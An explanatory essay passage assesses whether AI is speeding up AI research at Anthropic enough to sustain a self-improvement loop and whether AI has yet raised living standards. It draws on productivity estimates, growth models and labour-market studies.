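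One estimate is that, in practice, each additional point raises research staff's output by around 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from using AI for engineering. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the median answer was about four times. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to only about 0.6% more research effort, so the feedback dies away.

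This conclusion is uncertain. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% is enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

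But the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower, and the figure measures people's output, which is only one of the things that research needs. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible because, if AI quadruples the speed of some tasks and doesn't change the rest, research as a whole doubles in speed only when those tasks used to take two thirds of the time.

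A twofold speed-up over the same 16 points averages about 4% per point. That is too little for a self-sustaining loop, even if software efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that growth rate, the speed-up would be enough only if most of it came in the last few points, which is possible.

Anthropic's judgement about its own pace also has a weak basis. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's February finding, for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's research has shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating the whole job.

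Results from outside the companies don't clearly show a self-reinforcing loop either. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests a simpler explanation for the apparent leap in ability when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is that the model is larger than its predecessors. Repeating a jump that came from extra chips would require buying even more chips. The post also mentions Naam's attempt to put the model's score on Epoch's public scale, which made the leap look smaller, but the post's author suspected errors in the calculation.

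Anthropic's best reply is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, with great new ideas arriving years apart. If so, AI could drive most progress without ever having a great idea. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at a routine part of research, which is noticing that the evidence is weak and starting again. Better models may learn to do this, but until they do, people have to make those judgements, and AI can improve itself only as fast as people can make them.

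On present evidence, AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by less than a factor of two, and the self-improvement loop would probably fade if companies stopped adding chips and staff. A year of progress could be enough to make the loop sustain itself. Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, Anthropic would have crossed that threshold if the newer model made its research 15% more productive. Anthropic could measure this directly by randomly assigning the two models to research teams and comparing what they achieved.

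## Whether AI has raised living standards

Faster research at an AI company does not by itself make anyone outside the company better off. Forecasters who promise prosperity seldom say how they would measure it. Economists have at least four measures: output per hour worked, pay after inflation, benefits people get for free, and health.

### Measures that disagree

Output per hour, or labour productivity, limits how fast pay can rise in the long run. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0%, less than half as much. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same figures, puts the rise before inflation at 4.5%, so higher prices cancelled most of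 it.

Neither measure includes much of the benefit of a free chatbot. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure that benefit in 2025 by finding out how much Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They put it at about $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3% of GDP. Such figures are rough because people find it hard to price something they get for free.

Health can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, largely because fewer people died of drug overdoses and Covid-19. Judging whether this milestone has been met therefore requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

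### The standard estimate

Economists usually start from a simple formula:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saved on them

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. If AI cuts 10% from the cost of tasks that account for $5 of every $100 spent, it saves 50 cents, which raises TFP by 0.5%. This calculation comes from a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten and is accurate only for small changes.

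The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in 2024. His first draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes, gave an upper figure of 0.71% over ten years. The calculation runs as follows:

1. AI could help with about 19.9% of the economy's tasks.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%.
3. Early experiments with writers and call-centre staff showed savings of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15%.
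4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%.

In a later summary for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the saving at about 14% and the gain at 0.66%. If all of the gain went to wages, someone earning $60,000 would get about $400 more a year at the end of the decade. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer. In June 2026 he was still estimating about 0.55% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

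### Why later estimates are higher

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, Arnon (2025) used the same formula and got 1.5% by 2035. Much of the difference comes from tasks for which AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu left these out, while Arnon counted them at 70%, which helped to double the exposed share of the economy from 20% to 40%. Arnon also expected savings on labour costs to grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

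Arnon kept Acemoglu's assumption that companies will automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built for one job. A language model can do many jobs without being rebuilt for each one, so 23% may be much too low.

In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that it had cut the time by about 80%. By these estimates, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years and the models never improved. Anthropic couldn't see how long people spent checking or correcting the work after the chat ended, so the estimates overstate the time saved.

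In January 2026 Anthropic revised its estimate of how much AI could add to productivity growth to account for Claude's failures. The Decoder reported that, on API requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take under an hour and 45% of those that take over five hours. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the revised range as 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year. It also shows that Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates covered nearly the same share of the wage bill, a little under a fifth, but used different speedups. In the experiments Acemoglu used, AI made tasks up to 1.6 times as fast, while in the chats in Anthropic's later data it made them 9 to 12 times as fast.

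*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has the highest estimate, a gain of about 20% in ten years. It keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57% but replaces his 27% labour cost saving with 175%, a projection of how much more workers will produce as models grow. The estimate seems too high, because a worker who produces 175% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%, which gives a gain of about 7% in the same formula. Restoring the assumption that companies automate only 23% of exposed tasks lowers the gain to 1.7%, close to Arnon's figure.

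The US Congressional Budget Office expects that greater investment in AI and wider use of it will raise annual growth in total factor productivity by 0.1 percentage points, according to Third Way.

| Estimate | Main assumption | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 14% | 0.66% |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | Gradual investment and use | About 1% |
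| Arnon, 2025 | AI affects nearly 10% of GDP, and savings grow | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Everyone adopts AI, and it sometimes fails | About 4–7% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Everyone adopts AI, and it always succeeds | About 11% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | Workers produce 175% more on exposed tasks | About 20% |

The January row converts labour productivity into TFP at the ratio Anthropic used in November.

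The evidence on savings favours the smaller estimates. A review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in real workplaces. Newer models may raise productivity more, but the workplace figures are close to what Acemoglu and Arnon assumed.

### Growth if AI replaces most labour

Forecasts of explosive growth start from the possibility that AI could do nearly all work, which none of these estimates allows for. In an ordinary growth model, output depends on both workers and machines, so doubling only the machines yields less than twice the output. If machines can do every job, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines.

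Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, owners reinvest 25% of the output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The economy then grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. If AI researchers make the machines twice as productive, growth rises to 45%. But in today's economy a dollar of capital produces only about 33 cents a year, and at that rate growth would be 3.3%. Fast growth therefore requires machines that replace workers and also quickly earn back their cost.

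The main objection concerns the tasks that machines can't do. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and a value below 1 means that the inputs need each other. The table shows how far output could rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while people went on doing the rest as before:

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does half of the work, by cost | AI does 90% |
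|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

If the workers whose tasks AI took over all moved to the remaining tasks, the limits in the middle column would double and those in the last column would rise tenfold. At low elasticities, the economy still gets only one large rise, and further growth depends on improvements in the tasks humans still do.

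Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks are enough to prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but the slow improvement of human labour holds growth back. It contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks. The answer depends on whether some essential tasks will continue to require humans, which can't be determined from past growth figures.

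Official and academic forecasters are planning for neither outcome. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) projects that the US economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

### Amodei's and Altman's forecasts of abundance

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Some of the results he listed are fairly easy to check, such as preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases. The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives. If that happened in early 2027, as Anthropic has forecast, the progress would be due between 2032 and 2037, so the deadline hasn't passed. But anyone who denies that powerful AI has arrived can say the period hasn't started.

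Amodei also described 20% annual growth in developing countries, but as a dream scenario, so it is hardly a forecast. He was more definite about the risks, warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was still low in late 2026, but the period he gave runs until May 2030.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and sharing the proceeds. He calculated that every American adult would receive about $13,500 a year a decade later. This assumed that company shares and land would both double in value in ten years. Shares had grown that fast on average over the past century, but land had grown somewhat more slowly, and he expected AI to speed up its growth. The payment still depended much more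 on Congress than on AI. Congress has passed no such tax, but the ten years are not over. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he later forecast that intelligence and energy will be "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which is too vague to judge.

### The national figures

The Tribune reports that American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so it is not clear evidence that AI raised productivity. According to Parkiet, growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while AI use kept rising.

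Economists disagree about whether the productivity figures show an effect from AI. In early 2026 the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Since output kept growing, Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was finally raising productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, still saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. In March 2026, Alex Imas changed his mind in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* after revised figures persuaded him that the gains were starting to show.

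Weak hiring has other explanations. Economists cited in The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) blamed trade and immigration policies, which had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. Faster growth in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence of its effect. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reports that Goldman Sachs found this pattern in 2025, with the improvement concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting, but thought it premature to give AI all the credit. Those industries had also invested heavily in older software.

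Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027, which would be too little to see in the official figures. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, and in November the bureau raised it to 2.1%. That revision changes growth over the year by nearly 0.2 points, about twice the effect Arnon expects. Anthropic estimates an effect of 0.7 to 1.2 points, which should show up within a few years if companies adopt AI as fast as Anthropic assumed.

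### From faster work to finished products

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Among companies with revenues above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% over the year.

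These are opinions, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Profit is also a poor guide to living standards. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, so customers gain while profits stay flat.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, had better data on what happens to the time saved. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to find out when each began using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer in the same week one year earlier, because programmers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Programmers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents showed these changes:

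| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, the lowest value in the table of growth limits above. They also found that more new apps had been appearing in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie.

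Estimates of the gain also depend on whom researchers count. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 programmers, including many who used little or no AI, and estimates that AI raised their code contributions by only 3.6%. The study by Demirer and colleagues measures the effect on people who adopted AI tools, including newer tools.

### Who gains

Average income can rise while most people's incomes fall. If one household in ten gains $100,000 and the other nine lose $5,000 each, the average goes up by $5,500. American workers' share of output fell from 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, already a record low (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. That fall means about 2% less pay for the same output. But the share has been declining since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause.

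The clearest sign of losses is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of Americans up to July 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They allowed for problems that affect a whole company, such as falling sales. Employers could still have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

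Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark, where they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites their finding that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. The two results can both be right, because a company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of the people it already employs, and because the Danish workers mostly had early chatbots.

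So far, AI has caused fewer job losses than people expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many people expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year as reported such a reduction in 2026.

Governments could use higher tax revenue to compensate people whom AI makes worse off. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years. The US deficit would then be 3.7% of GDP in 2035 instead of 6.2%. But the scenario assumes continued full employment. If displaced workers can't find new jobs, the government will collect less in tax just when more people need help.

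### Whether prosperity has to wait for self-improvement

Murray hoped for a "Prosperity Engine" from a program he thought would lead to the singularity, and most later timetables also put widespread wealth near the end. A modest rise in living standards could come sooner, because every estimate based on Hulten's formula assumes people use AI as a tool, and none requires AI to design its successor. If Arnon is right, the gain has already begun, although it does not yet show up in the national figures.

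Sales of useful AI can also help bring about self-improvement, since they pay for chips and researchers. Yudkowsky hoped for this when he planned to build an industry around his framework. But companies can earn that money without raising average living standards, for example by selling tools that help one firm take customers from another.

Economic growth of 20% a year would probably come after self-improving software. Cheap robots that could do every job might produce that growth without it, but nobody knows how to build them, and the most likely way to find out soon is for AI to do much of the research. Even then there could be a long delay, because an AI company could improve its software several times in the years it takes to test one new drug or build one power station.
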